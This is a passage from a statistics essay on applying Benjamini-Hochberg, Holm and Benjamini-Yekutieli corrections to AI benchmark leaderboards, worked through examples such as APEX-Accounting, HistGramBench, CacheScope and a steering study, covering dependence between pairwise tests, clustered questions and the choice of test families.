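The last column assumes a standard error of 1.8 points, inferred from the interval for GLM-5.2 against Grok-4.5. The three narrow gaps, at 3.7 and 3.8 points, are significant under BH but not under Holm.

That estimate is rough, but the adjusted p-values lead to almost the same conclusion. The three narrow gaps occupy ranks 32 to 34. An adjusted value of at least 0.01 at rank 32 means that the unadjusted p-value is at least 0.01 × 32/36, or 0.0089. Holm's limit at that rank is 0.05/5, or 0.0100. Unless the p-value fell between 0.0089 and 0.0100, Holm would have stopped there and rejected none of the three. Bonferroni would certainly have rejected none. Rejecting none would have left the leaderboard without an established leader.

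BH loses so few discoveries here because its limit at rank i is i/m times the target level. When it rejects nearly every hypothesis, that fraction is close to 1 and the limit is close to the uncorrected 0.05. The FDR can still be low, because there are few true null hypotheses to produce false discoveries and many true discoveries. Suppose that two of the 36 pairs were exactly tied, and that the other 34 gaps were large enough that the tests always detected them. With independent tests, the FDR would be 0.05 × 2/36, or about 0.3 percent. The probability of at least one false discovery would be about 9.5 percent, because BH would test both tied pairs at close to 0.05. Holm would keep that probability just under 5 percent.

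A second set of tests in the same paper shows how strict BH can be when few differences are clear. Benchek and colleagues ran eight of the models in two harnesses, the software that passes a model its task and carries out its tool calls. They compared the harnesses on two metrics, which made 16 tests. Four of the 95 percent intervals excluded zero, but only one result survived BH, a gain of 7.5 points for Grok-4.5. For any other result to survive, the second-smallest p-value had to be at most 0.00625, the third at most 0.0094, or the fourth at most 0.0125. Claude-Opus-4.8's gain of 2.2 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 4.2, did not survive. It might well have done so in a family of tests with as many clear differences as the leaderboard.

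### Three pairs with the same adjusted p-value

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm to another leaderboard with nine models and 36 pairs. The scores came from a published table for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 14,042 questions, and ranged from 69.4 percent for Llama 3 8B to 89.9 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not significant:

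- GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points.
- Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0 points.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points.

All three pairs have an adjusted p-value of 0.065 because the Holm correction doesn't allow an adjusted value to be lower than the one before it. These pairs have the three largest of the 36 p-values, so the correction multiplies them by 3, 2 and 1, from smallest to largest. The smallest must be about 0.022, because three times that is 0.065. The products for the other two are no higher than 0.065, so the correction sets both to 0.065. The shared value therefore reflects only the strongest of the three results. Chandrahas advises readers to treat Holm-adjusted p-values as a corrected threshold, not as a precise estimate for each comparison.

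The other five pairs of neighbors also share a value, 0.0036, for a different reason. Chandrahas estimated the p-values by randomly shuffling scores between the models. With about 10,000 shuffles, no p-value can be lower than 0.0001, and 36 times that is 0.0036.

The choice of correction determines whether this leaderboard has any ties. A normal approximation based on the published scores gives the three doubtful pairs p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029. Holm again gives all three the same adjusted p-value, now 0.052, so it rejects none of their null hypotheses at 0.05. BH would reject all 36 null hypotheses because the largest p-value is below 0.05.

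Part of the doubt arises because the models' answers to individual questions are not public. Without them, Chandrahas could not run paired tests and treated the scores as if they came from separate samples. If the correlation between models were 0.5, as in Miller's example, the standard errors would shrink by about 30 percent and the three Holm-adjusted values would drop to about 0.003 or less. Chandrahas therefore calls three an upper bound on the number of non-significant neighbors.

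### Thirty-six correlations on which BH and Holm disagree

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) reports results under both rules. The benchmark tests whether an assistant acts on needs the user has implied but not stated. It has three parts. Emergent items require an inference from one detail early in a conversation, and Critical items require the assistant to combine several details. Recovery items come after the user has signaled that the task is finished, when the assistant can still offer a useful next step.

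Harfi and colleagues wanted to know whether these parts measure anything that standard benchmarks miss. They took 16 models' scores on the three parts and on six standard benchmarks, and calculated the correlation between every two of the nine measures. That makes 36 correlations, each with the null hypothesis that the true correlation is zero. The last-but-one row follows from their totals:

| Correlation between | Pairs | Uncorrected | BH | Holm |
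|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard benchmarks | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Emergent and a standard benchmark | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Critical and a standard benchmark | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recovery and a standard benchmark | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two parts of ProactBench | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 36 | 33 | 33 | 26 |

BH removes none of the results, because 33 of the p-values are small enough to put its limit at 0.046. Holm stops at the 27th p-value, where its limit is 0.005. With only 16 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.50 to pass BH and about 0.65 to pass Holm. Recovery's average correlation with the standard benchmarks is 0.51, which lies between these two minimums.

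Harfi and colleagues present the last column as the stricter check on their claim that Recovery measures something different. But that claim is that a correlation is weak, and a stricter correction makes it easier to find no significant correlation. Holm protects against reporting a relationship that doesn't exist, not against missing one that does, which is the error that would undermine their claim. Under BH, three of the six Recovery correlations remain significant, so on that analysis Recovery is partly predictable from standard benchmarks.

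Comparing the correlations directly gives better evidence. The standard benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.83 with each other, compared with 0.51 for Recovery, and the 95 percent bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 0.08 to 0.57. The difference is probably real, but 16 models are too few to estimate its size precisely.

### Mapping the differences or naming a winner

The choice between BH and Holm should depend on the claim. BH suits someone who wants to know which of the 36 gaps are real, because they can tolerate a few errors.

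The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American students, is a precedent. It compares results between states, and 50 states make 1,225 pairs. *Controlling Error in Multiple Comparisons* (Williams, Jones and Tukey, 1999) used examples from the assessment to compare Bonferroni, Hochberg's 1988 rule and BH. NCES, the federal agency that runs the assessment, cites the paper for the view that family-wise procedures are conservative in large families, and considers the FDR procedure more suitable.

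The claim "Claude-Fable-5 is the best model" is wrong if any rival is better, even when 33 discoveries elsewhere in the table are correct. It therefore needs family-wise control, like the hospital's choice of one treatment in the 1995 paper.

Rank intervals show what this means for a whole leaderboard. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly above it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly below it. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) calculates such intervals with Holm for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. For APEX-Accounting, the intervals depend on whether the three narrow gaps count:

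| Model | Score | Ranks using all 34 gaps | Ranks without the three narrow gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Fable-5 | 56.4 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Muse-Spark-1.1 | 52.6 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.5 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 48.0 | 4 | 3–4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Grok-4.5 | 40.8 | 5–6 | 5–7 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 37.0 | 7 | 6–7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 32.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4 | 9 | 9 |

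The fourth column is what Holm would give if it kept the other 31 gaps. Two models could then be the best.

Family-wise control also depends on which comparisons are in the family. If someone had asked beforehand whether Claude-Fable-5 beats each of the other eight models, Holm would have corrected only eight p-values. The largest, for Muse-Spark-1.1, would have had a limit of 0.05, and all eight comparisons would have passed. But Claude-Fable-5 was chosen because of its scores, and Holm's guarantee for eight tests chosen in advance does not automatically apply to tests chosen after seeing the results.

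*The Leaderboard Lottery* measures how often the top-ranked model is the true best. It uses data simulated to match the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the true best model is known. When the questions are redrawn at random, the top-ranked model is the true best between 0 and 58 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary 95 percent intervals around each model's score do not reveal this, because they do not account for picking the highest of many scores.

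The paper's remedy is multiple comparisons with the best, which returns a set of possible winners. Roughly, a model stays in the set unless it is significantly behind another model. A paired bootstrap sets the margin so that the set includes the true best model at least 95 percent of the time. Across six simulated leaderboard tasks, the sets contained 8 to 35 models.

The range of 0 to 58 percent may overstate the harm to someone choosing a model. When dozens of models are nearly equal, the reported winner is rarely the best, but it may be only a fraction of a point behind. The sets can also be small. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) uses a less demanding correction on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and narrows the set to one model.

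A set of possible winners also assumes a fixed mix of questions. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that rankings on MMLU vary substantially between subjects. (This is Yuval Benjamini, not the Yoav Benjamini of the 1995 paper.) On APEX-Accounting, Claude-Fable-5 leads in three of the four task types, but Muse-Spark-1.1 leads by 0.4 points on explaining budget variances. Muse-Spark-1.1 also fully solved 18 tasks that Claude-Fable-5 never did, while Claude-Fable-5 fully solved 16 that Muse-Spark-1.1 never did. Ranking the models by tasks fully solved could have produced a different leader.

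### If no two models are exactly equal

All these error rates count a discovery as false only when the null hypothesis is exactly true. Critics object that two different models will never have exactly the same true score, because some difference would appear at enough decimal places. If they are right, no discovery on a leaderboard is false, so the FDR and the family-wise error rate are both zero, even for a rule that rejects every null hypothesis.

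It is hard to deny the premise that two models from different companies differ at least slightly. The premise may fail when someone compares two copies of one model or tests a change of settings that has no effect, but such cases are unusual on a leaderboard. The statistician John Tukey accepted the premise but drew a different conclusion from it. In 1991 he set out three questions to ask about a quantity, in order of importance, and *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* (2024) starts from these questions. The first is whether the data show the direction of the difference. On this view, the error to control is a wrong sign, such as reporting that Grok-4.5 is better than Kimi-K2.7-Code when it is worse.

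BH controls this error as well. The directional FDR is the expected share of discoveries for which the analyst reports the wrong direction. The proof for the ordinary FDR needs only one change. Suppose that a true gap is positive, however small. To report it as negative, the analyst must observe a gap far enough below zero, and a two-sided test with a limit of L gives that a probability of at most L/2. Each hypothesis therefore adds at most q/(2m) to the error rate, where a true null hypothesis would have added q/m. With m hypotheses and no exact ties, and provided that the tests are independent,

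directional FDR ≤ q/2

If m₀ of the pairs are exactly tied and reporting either direction for them counts as an error, the bound becomes (q/2) × (1 + m₀/m), which is still at most q.

For APEX-Accounting the bound is 2.5 percent, which is less than one wrong direction in a list of 34. The actual rate should be much lower, because the bound assumes every true gap is close to zero. Leaderboard tests are not independent because they share models, so the guarantee is less secure than the formula implies.

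The reply to the objection works, but it changes a discovery from a claim that two models differ, which was true before anyone ran the test, to a claim that one is ahead of the other. That claim can be wrong, and leaderboard readers want to know how often it is.

Even when the sign of a gap is correct, its size is still uncertain. In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli published a method that adjusts confidence intervals when the analyst reports only the discoveries. If BH makes R discoveries among m tests, each interval gets a confidence level of 1 − Rq/m. For the 34 leaderboard gaps, that level is 95.3 percent, so the usual intervals hardly change. For the single surviving result in the harness comparison, it is 99.7 percent, which makes the interval about 50 percent wider. *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* compares this method with one that guarantees coverage for each selected result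 separately, and finds that the 2005 method determines more signs.

### From separate tests to one model of all the scores

Researchers compared machine learning systems in pairs long before language models had leaderboards. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed papers from a leading conference from 1999 to 2003. Between a quarter and a half of the relevant papers compared methods statistically, and only a few each year applied a Bonferroni correction. Demšar recommended starting with the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each data set and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than expected by chance, and making corrected comparisons only if it finds a difference. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, asked on which data sets one system beats another, and recommended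 the Holm procedure. In one of their examples, two systems label parts of speech in 23 languages. Eleven p-values are below 0.05. Eight would remain significant under BH, and six do under Holm. The newer system scores higher in three of those six languages and the older one in the other three, so a count of significant results alone would not show that neither system is better overall.

Mandujano Reyes revives the idea of a single opening test for language models. A mixed-effects model describes all the scores at once:

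score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the question + noise

The question effect accounts for differences in difficulty, as pairing does for two models, and another term can represent groups of related questions. The first test's null hypothesis is that all the model effects are equal. In the simulation with four equally good models, a simpler version of this analysis produced a false positive in 5.2 percent of runs, close to the intended 5 percent. On the MMLU-Pro scores of the six small models, the p-value was 0.0005 with the question effect and 0.013 without it.

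The opening test shows only that some models differ, which is already clear on APEX-Accounting, where scores run from 24 to 56 percent. One weak model can make the test significant, and uncorrected comparisons among the others would then still produce too many false positives. Mandujano Reyes therefore recommends correcting the pairwise comparisons that follow, using Holm or Bonferroni when the analyst wants an exact guarantee.

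The mixed model is most useful when the questions come in groups or some models have missing answers, but it is easy to set up wrongly. Mandujano Reyes first included an effect for the subject of each question but not for the question itself, and the standard error of a gap was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of the paired tests. The corrected version confirmed two of the three gaps that had survived Bonferroni and Holm. The third, between Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

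## Six models redrawing historical diagrams: comparisons that are not independent

The proof that BH controls the false discovery rate assumes independent tests, but the pairwise tests on a leaderboard are not independent because they share models. An analyst can apply BH anyway or use a stricter version that controls the rate under any dependence. *HistGramBench* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both analyses for six inexpensive AI models.

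The benchmark has 2,507 diagrams from mathematical books and journals printed between 1551 and 1933. A model sees a scanned diagram and writes a short program that redraws it. The score is the share of known facts about the diagram, such as which lines are parallel, that the new drawing reproduces. Answers that produce no drawing score zero, and they made up 27 to 49 percent of answers, depending on the model.

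The diagrams fall into 87 groups of related works. Tran and colleagues averaged each model's scores within every group and ran a paired t-test on the 87 differences for each of the 15 pairs. They applied BH at a target level of 0.10, then repeated the analysis with the Benjamini-Yekutieli adjustment (BY), which for 15 tests divides the target level by 3.32. The last column follows from their results:

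| Model | Score | Possible ranks, BH | Possible ranks, BY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.589 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.524 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.391 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.309 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.300 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | 0.197 | 6 | 6 |

BH made 14 discoveries and BY made 13. The only difference was the top pair, whose adjusted p-value rose from 0.089 to 0.295.

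That pair has the 14th smallest of the 15 p-values, so its unadjusted p-value must be about 0.089 × 14/15, or 0.083, which would not pass the usual threshold of 0.05 even without a correction. It passes BH because the target level is 0.10 and 13 other pairs are clearly different, which puts the limit at 14 × 0.10/15, or 0.093. Under BY the limit is 0.028.

### How a shared model links two tests

Suppose the scores of models A, B and C have independent noise, each with variance σ². The differences A − B and A − C then each have variance 2σ². Both contain A's noise, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is σ²/(2σ²), or +0.5. B's noise enters A − B with a minus sign and B − C with a plus sign, so their correlation is −0.5. Two differences with no model in common are uncorrelated.

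Real models also answer the same questions, so the difficulty of those questions affects all their scores. Pairing removes this effect to the extent that it is equal across models, and the calculation then applies to the remaining variation.

The sign of a correlation depends on which model the analyst subtracts from which. Writing C − B in place of B − C turns −0.5 into +0.5. Reversing one difference changes the sign of its correlations with both of the others, so the number of negative correlations stays odd, and no choice of directions makes all three positive.

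With six models, each pair has a model in common with 8 of the other 14 pairs, or 57 percent. With K models, the share is 4/(K + 1), which is 40 percent for nine models and less than 10 percent for 41.

### The positive-dependence condition

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that BH also works when the test statistics have a form of dependence called "positive regression dependency on each one from a subset" (PRDS). Here, a larger test statistic means stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

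Some events stay true when test statistics increase, such as "at least three of them exceed 2". PRDS requires that, for every such event and every true null hypothesis, the probability of the event given that the hypothesis's statistic equals x never falls as x rises. Under this condition, the FDR of BH is at most q × m₀/m, the same bound as for independent tests.

In the proof for independent tests, more discoveries loosen the limit but make each false one count for less, and these effects balance. Under PRDS, a small p-value from a true null hypothesis tends to come with other small p-values. The false discovery is then a smaller share of a longer list, so each true null hypothesis still adds at most q/m to the false share on average.

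Some model comparisons meet the condition. One example is a set of one-sided tests of whether each of several new models beats the same baseline, with normally distributed scores. The differences all share the baseline's noise, so they are positively correlated. Benjamini and Yekutieli give the equivalent case of comparing several treatments with one control group.

Two-sided tests of all pairs do not satisfy PRDS, as an example with three models shows. Suppose that A and B have the same true score and that C's true score is three standard errors higher. If the observed gap between A and B is zero, C's observed lead over B exceeds two standard errors 88 percent of the time. If the observed gap between A and B is three standard errors in either direction, this probability drops to 64 percent. The noise that separated A from B is equally likely to have lowered B, which makes C's lead over B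 easier to detect, or raised B toward C, which can hide the lead. A larger gap between A and B is therefore stronger evidence against a true null hypothesis but makes the real difference between B and C less likely to be detected, which violates PRDS.

BH may still control the false discovery rate for pairwise comparisons, because PRDS is sufficient for the bound but not necessary. Benjamini and Yekutieli left the pairwise case open.

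### A correction for any dependence

For tests that may not meet PRDS, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH controls the FDR under any dependence if the analyst first divides q by

c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For 15 tests, the divisor c(m) is 3.32, so a target level of 0.10 becomes 0.030. For 36 tests it is 4.17, so 0.05 becomes 0.012. The divisor grows roughly with the logarithm of m. Equivalently, the analyst can multiply each BH-adjusted p-value by c(m) and cap the result at 1. With 15 tests, an adjusted p-value of 0.089 becomes 0.295.

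We can see why this divisor is enough by cutting the range from 0 to q into m strips of equal width, q/m. With 15 tests at q = 0.10, each strip is 0.0067 wide, and a p-value of 0.018 falls in the third. BH's limit reaches the third strip only if BH makes at least three discoveries. So if this p-value belongs to a true null hypothesis and BH rejects it, it accounts for at most a third of the discoveries. In general, a true null hypothesis with a p-value in strip j adds at most 1/j to the share of discoveries that are false.

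The p-value of a true null hypothesis lands in each strip with probability q/m, whatever the other tests do. Its average contribution is therefore at most

(q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

Adding up the contributions of the m₀ true null hypotheses gives an FDR of at most q × c(m) × m₀/m. Dividing q by c(m) in advance restores the original bound.

The unadjusted procedure reaches this worst case only if a p-value in strip j always comes with exactly j discoveries. Mathematicians can construct such a dependence, so no smaller divisor works in general. But Benjamini and Yekutieli called a closely related construction by Hommel "quite bizarre", and they thought their own adjustment was very often unnecessary.

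Holm's rule is an alternative to BY that controls the stricter family-wise error rate under any dependence. In a large family, BY is more lenient than Holm at most ranks, but for 15 tests its limit is higher only from rank 5 to rank 11. At rank 14, where the top pair of HistGramBench is, Holm's limit at a level of 0.10 is 0.050 and BY's is 0.028. When nearly every pair of models differs, Holm gives a stronger guarantee and is also easier to pass at the ranks in doubt.

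On the accounting leaderboard of Benchek and colleagues, BY would keep the 31 clear gaps. It would keep the three narrow ones only if their BH-adjusted p-values were below 0.012, and the estimated standard error of 1.8 points puts them nearer 0.04. An analyst who switched from BH to BY would probably lose the same three gaps as with Holm, and would have a weaker guarantee than Holm's. The analyst could instead replace p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence that requires no assumption about how the tests depend on each other.

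### BH on all pairwise comparisons

BY guards against patterns of dependence that pairwise comparisons may never produce. Evidence on whether BH controls the false discovery rate in pairwise comparisons is favorable, though most of it comes from comparisons of more than six groups, measured on separate samples rather than on the same questions.

Williams, Jones and Tukey simulated the problem in their 1999 paper on state test scores. One application had 41 groups, or 820 pairs. When every group had a different true mean, BH kept the directional FDR, which counts wrong signs, at or below half the target level, the same bound as for independent tests. They concluded that BH was "the best available choice".

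Proofs for pairwise comparisons are more limited. *Asymptotic False Discovery Control of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Pairwise Comparisons* (Liu, Leung and Shao, 2017) reports that Yekutieli (2008) gave an example in which pairwise tests violate PRDS, and proved BH valid, under some conditions, when all the means are equal. The 2017 paper proves that the directional FDR stays within the bound that holds for independent tests, in the limit as the number of groups and the observations per group both grow. The proof allows unequal variances and non-normal data, but it needs at least one very large difference between two groups. It works because, as groups are added, the pairs that share a group with any given pair become a small minority, so the false positives average out. With 41 groups, fewer than one pair in ten shares a group with a given pair. With six models more than half do,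 and the theorem gives little guidance for such a small family.

Simulations partly fill this gap. An earlier version of the paper, *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, has results for 5, 15, 30 and 40 groups with 40 to 400 observations each. Liu and colleagues drew the true means from a normal distribution, so no two were equal, and used noise with heavier tails than the normal. They ran BH 500 times in each setting at a target level of 0.20, for which the bound is 0.10:

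| Typical spread of the true means | Highest directional FDR, 5 groups | Highest directional FDR, 40 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The spread is in the units of the data, and the noise had a standard deviation of a little over 1. The error rate was highest when the true means were almost identical, because the sign of an observed difference is then nearly random. The error rate was no higher with five groups than with 40, which is some reassurance for a benchmark with six models.

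In these simulations each group had its own observations, but on HistGramBench and most leaderboards, all the models answer the same questions and the analyst uses paired tests. If two models are near copies, their noise will be correlated even after pairing, and the pattern of +0.5, −0.5 and 0 will no longer hold. Neither the theorem nor the simulations cover that case.

Statisticians suspected for decades that the FDR of BH never exceeds its target level for two-sided normal tests in general. Sun reports that Dobriban has now found a counterexample, in which BH at a target level of 0.01 has an FDR above 0.0104. In that design, a single source of noise affects all the tests. On rare occasions it makes true null hypotheses look false while hiding real effects, so the list of rejected hypotheses is short and contains many errors. Lei has shown that as the target level becomes very small, the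 FDR can be a slowly growing multiple of it.

The excess in the counterexample is tiny compared with the factor of 3.32 that BY allows for. Sun explains that the average error usually stays near its target in ordinary data because noise that produces extra false discoveries often produces extra true ones too, which partly offsets the change in the false share. In simulations with 10,000 tests and a typical correlation of 0.14, the average false share was within about 1 percent of its value under independence, but the standard deviation of the false share rose from 13 to 81 percent of that value. The pairwise differences of six models have a typical correlation of about 0.38, which is too strong for Sun's approximation, but the warning about single lists probably applies even more strongly to them.

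BH is therefore a reasonable main analysis for all pairwise comparisons, with BY or Holm as a check on results that barely pass. On HistGramBench, the difference between the top two models failed this check, but there were stronger reasons than dependence between the tests to distrust the ranking of first and second place. When Tran and colleagues varied the scoring rules, including which AI judges decided the facts that a program could not check, the pair's BH-adjusted p-value ranged from 0.022 to 0.84. The gap of 0.065 was also less than half of the 0.14 that they had registered in advance as a practically meaningful difference.

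### When the test items are related

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) allows for dependence between tests. But like BH, it cannot correct p-values that are too small because the analyst treated related questions as independent. This is also a risk on the accounting leaderboard.

Tran and colleagues averaged the scores within each group of diagrams before testing, so the t-tests used 87 group averages instead of 2,507 separate scores. They did this because diagrams from the same book share a printer, an engraver and a set of drawing conventions, and a model that does badly on one will often do badly on the rest. The largest group has 669 diagrams, and counting each of them as independent evidence would have greatly overstated the precision.

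This choice also gives every group equal weight, so 56 journal articles with only 142 diagrams between them make up 64 percent of the score. If every diagram had equal weight instead, the top two models would score 0.571 and 0.489 rather than 0.589 and 0.524. The order of the six models would stay the same, but the gap between first and second place would widen from 0.065 to 0.082.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* measures how much related questions can matter. It examines the ten highest-ranked models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and compares each model with the next one down. Suppose one model is much better than its neighbor at law but no better at physics. The difference between them then depends heavily on which subjects the benchmark happens to include. The design effect measures the cost:

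design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ICC

Here k is the average number of questions per subject, about 859. ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how much more alike the per-question differences are within a subject than across subjects. The number of questions needed to detect a given gap is multiplied by the design effect, and the standard error is multiplied by its square root. Because k is so large, even a tiny correlation greatly increases the design effect. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the ICC is 0.036, which gives a design effect of 31.5.

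The paper calls a pair unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent power at α = 0.05. This amounts to an observed gap of less than 2.8 standard errors. Four of the nine neighboring pairs are unresolved if all the questions are independent, and six are unresolved once the calculation allows for subjects. The required sample sizes imply these distances from zero for the three pairs whose status is most affected:

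| Ranks compared | Gap (points) | Standard errors, ignoring subjects | Standard errors, allowing for subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The first two pairs become unresolved. The standard for resolving a pair is stricter than significance, and the gap between fourth and fifth place still has a p-value of about 0.01. BH at 0.05 would make six discoveries among the nine pairs when ignoring subjects and four when allowing for them, with the second and third pairs in the table dropping out. BY on the original p-values would have kept all six. On this leaderboard, related questions are a much bigger threat to the conclusions than related comparisons.

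Fourteen subjects are few for estimating a correlation, but resampling them left five or six pairs unresolved in 99.9 percent of runs. Assigning questions to 14 random groups brought the count back to four, as it should. The count depends more on how the analyst groups the questions than on which subjects are sampled. Splitting every subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved.

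Whether to treat subjects as clusters depends on the claim. Doing so assumes that the 14 subjects are a sample from a wider range, and that the ranking should apply to that whole range. For someone who cares only about these 14, in these proportions, the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty, and the 6.61-point gap is secure. The wider claim suits most uses of a leaderboard, because people rarely choose a model to answer questions in exactly the benchmark's mix of subjects.

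## Eighty-one comparisons of image and video generators: which tests to correct together

Six models make 15 pairs, so the family of tests on HistGramBench was easy to define. Many studies have no obvious family, and the analyst's choice of which tests to correct together can change the results.

In *CacheScope*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decided which tests to correct together before they looked at their results. They study diffusion models, which generate an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. Each step runs a large neural network, so developers save time by skipping some steps and estimating their output from earlier ones. CacheScope is a rule for choosing which steps to compute in full. Lyu and colleagues compared it with the rule in DiCache, an existing method, and with a third rule that uses the same measurements differently.

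They ran all three rules on 32 prompts with the image generator FLUX.1-dev and the video generator Wan2.1, and measured how far each output was from the one the generator produces without skipping. Their main measure was LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person. They also used two similarity measures, PSNR and SSIM. For each comparison, they counted the prompts on which each rule did better and tested the split against fair coin tosses, as in McNemar's test.

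Lyu and colleagues declared two families of tests and ran BH on each at a target level of 0.05. The confirmatory family has four tests, which compare CacheScope with DiCache on LPIPS for each generator at two speeds. CacheScope won all four, with median LPIPS 24 to 46 percent lower. The exploratory family has the other 77 tests, of which 62 had p-values below 0.05 and 61 survived BH.

Correcting the four confirmatory tests separately protects them from the stricter threshold that many weak exploratory tests would impose. If all 81 tests had been corrected together and none of the 77 exploratory tests had produced a small p-value, the four confirmatory p-values would have had to be below about 0.0025 for all four to pass. Corrected separately, they only had to be below 0.05. The separation made no difference in this study because the largest of the four p-values was 0.00012, which would pass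 even a Bonferroni correction for all 81 tests.

### Two borderline results in five possible families

The weakest surviving result in the exploratory family has a p-value of 0.039. It is the 61st smallest of 77, so its limit is 61 × 0.05/77, or 0.0396. The next p-value is 0.043, and its limit is 0.0403, so it fails. Both results concern SSIM on Wan2.1. The published p-values also show what would have happened in other families:

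| Family | Tests | Limit for 0.039 | Limit for 0.043 | Which survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory family as declared | 77 | 0.0396 | 0.0403 | 0.039 |
| Plus the four confirmatory tests | 81 | 0.0401 | 0.0407 | 0.039 |
| Plus nine comparisons with too few prompts | 86 | 0.0355 | 0.0360 | neither |
| Only comparisons that involve CacheScope | 53 | 0.0377 | 0.0387 | neither |
| Plus 31 tests with p-values near zero | 108 | 0.0426 | 0.0431 | both |

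The third row adds nine comparisons that Lyu and colleagues reported but did not test. They used only prompts on which both rules had skipped the same number of steps, and these nine comparisons had at most five such prompts each. Even a unanimous result on five prompts has a p-value of 0.0625. They could legitimately leave these comparisons out because they had set a minimum of eight prompts in advance, and the number of prompts does not depend on which rule did better.

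The fourth row leaves out 24 tests that compare CacheScope's two rivals with each other, 21 of which were discoveries. Those discoveries give no information about CacheScope, but they raise the limit for the tests that do involve it, and without them the 0.039 result is no longer a discovery.

That result was fragile in any case. It rests on nine prompts, and a p-value of 0.039 means they split eight to one. If one more prompt had gone the other way, the p-value would have been 0.18. Lyu and colleagues report the narrow margin themselves.

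### Padding a family with easy discoveries

The last row of the table illustrates a well-known weakness of the FDR. Adding k certain discoveries to a family changes the limit at rank i from i × q/m to (i + k) × q/(m + k), which approaches q as k grows. An analyst could easily find such tests, for example by testing whether each rule's images are closer to the original than random noise is.

The FDR guarantee still holds for the padded family, because the extra true discoveries lower the share of false ones, but it doesn't hold for the tests the analyst cares about. Suppose that 20 tests of interest all have true null hypotheses, and the analyst adds 80 certain discoveries. BH at 0.05 keeps the FDR of the 100 tests at 1 percent, but it now rejects any of the 20 whose p-value is at or below 81 × 0.05/100, or 0.0405. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery among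 the 20 is at least 56 percent, compared with 5 percent without the padding.

Padding of this kind does not affect Holm's rule. After rejecting the null hypotheses for the 31 certain discoveries, the rule applies the same limits to the other 77 tests as it would without those 31.

The usual defenses are to fix the families before seeing the results, keep the confirmatory tests separate, and report the size of each family. An analyst could still plan to include easy tests, so listing what each family contains also helps. Lyu and colleagues did all of this and published the p-values of all 16 exploratory tests that failed.

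Although the exploratory family was declared, Lyu and colleagues had registered only 32 of its 77 tests in advance, at two speeds for each generator. The other 45, including both borderline ones, came from six settings they added later. They chose one of these settings because CacheScope's lead over the third rule had disappeared at the same proportion of skipped steps on FLUX.1-dev. They therefore checked the original 32 tests separately. BH rejected 31 of them, and it also rejected all 31 in the larger family.

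### 408 tests together or 22 at a time

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, used both large and small families of tests. They steered language models by adding a fixed vector to the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each vector was the average difference between the activations for figurative and literal sentences in one language. They wanted to know whether a vector from Chinese metaphors, for example, would also produce more metaphors in English.

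Their main analysis has 408 comparisons across four models, six languages and four figures of speech, with about 500 prompts each. Steering raised the average share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1 to 20.4 percent. After one BH correction for all 408 tests, 233 increases and 6 decreases were significant. In a second analysis, where the vector and the output were in the same language, they corrected the 22 tests for each model separately, and 61 of the 88 tests showed a significant increase.

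Correcting all 408 tests together suits a claim about the whole set, such as that steering often works across languages. With 239 discoveries and a target level of 0.05, the p-value limit is 239 × 0.05/408, or 0.029, for every model and figure of speech, including those with few clear effects. Llama had only 36 discoveries in 102 tests. If its tests were corrected separately, the limit for the 36th discovery would be 0.018. Sarcasm had 12 discoveries in 48 tests, two of them decreases, and its separate limit for the 12th would be 0.0125. The 5 percent false discovery rate may not hold for those 12 sarcasm results on their own.

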